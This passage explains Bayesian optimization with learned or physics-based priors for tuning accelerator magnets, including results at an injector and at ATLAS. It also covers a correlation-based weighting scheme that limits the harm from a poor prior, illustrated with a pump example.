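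In a larger simulation with 73 magnets, Bayesian optimization with a good prior did better after one step than ordinary Bayesian optimization did after 900. The prior was learned from the same simulation software used in the test, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would work on a real machine.

On the real injector, with nine settings, the prior came from physics simulations calibrated to measurements. Its predictions correlated only weakly with the machine's behavior, at 0.29. The search with a constant prior needed five more steps on average than the search with the physics prior to reach the same beam size, but it overtook that search after about ten steps. There were only four runs of each. The physics prior helped the optimizer find the right region and then seems to have hindered the fine tuning.

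A second experiment tuned five magnet settings at ATLAS, a heavy-ion accelerator. The prior was trained on 3,000 measurements with a nitrogen beam, and the optimizer then tuned an oxygen beam. Over 20 runs, the optimizer did much better with this prior than with a constant one, but its advantage shrank with less accurate priors. One poor prior, with an average correlation of −0.2, gave widely varying results. Performance depended heavily on the quality of the prior, but the prior was built from past data instead of physical equations.

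To limit the harm from a bad prior, Boltz and colleagues blend it with a constant:

m′(x) = w·m(x) + (1 − w)·constant

One version lowers the weight w steadily from 1 to 0 over the first ten steps. Another sets it according to r, the correlation between the prior's predictions and the measurements so far:

w = r − 0.2, limited to between 0 and 1

A prior with r = 0.69 gets a weight of 0.49, one with r = 0.29 gets 0.09, and one with a negative correlation gets zero. In simulation, this weighting brought even the worst prior close to the performance of a constant prior. Boltz and colleagues did not test the weights on either machine.

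The weight changes slowly when an effect starts abruptly. For the first three pump measurements, the cubic model has a perfect correlation and a weight of 0.80. After a fourth measurement at v = 2, where the model predicts 16 and the pump delivers 11, the correlation is still 0.95 and the weight is 0.75. The new measurement itself lowers the Gaussian process's prediction near v = 2, but getting that measurement requires running the pump while it cavitates.
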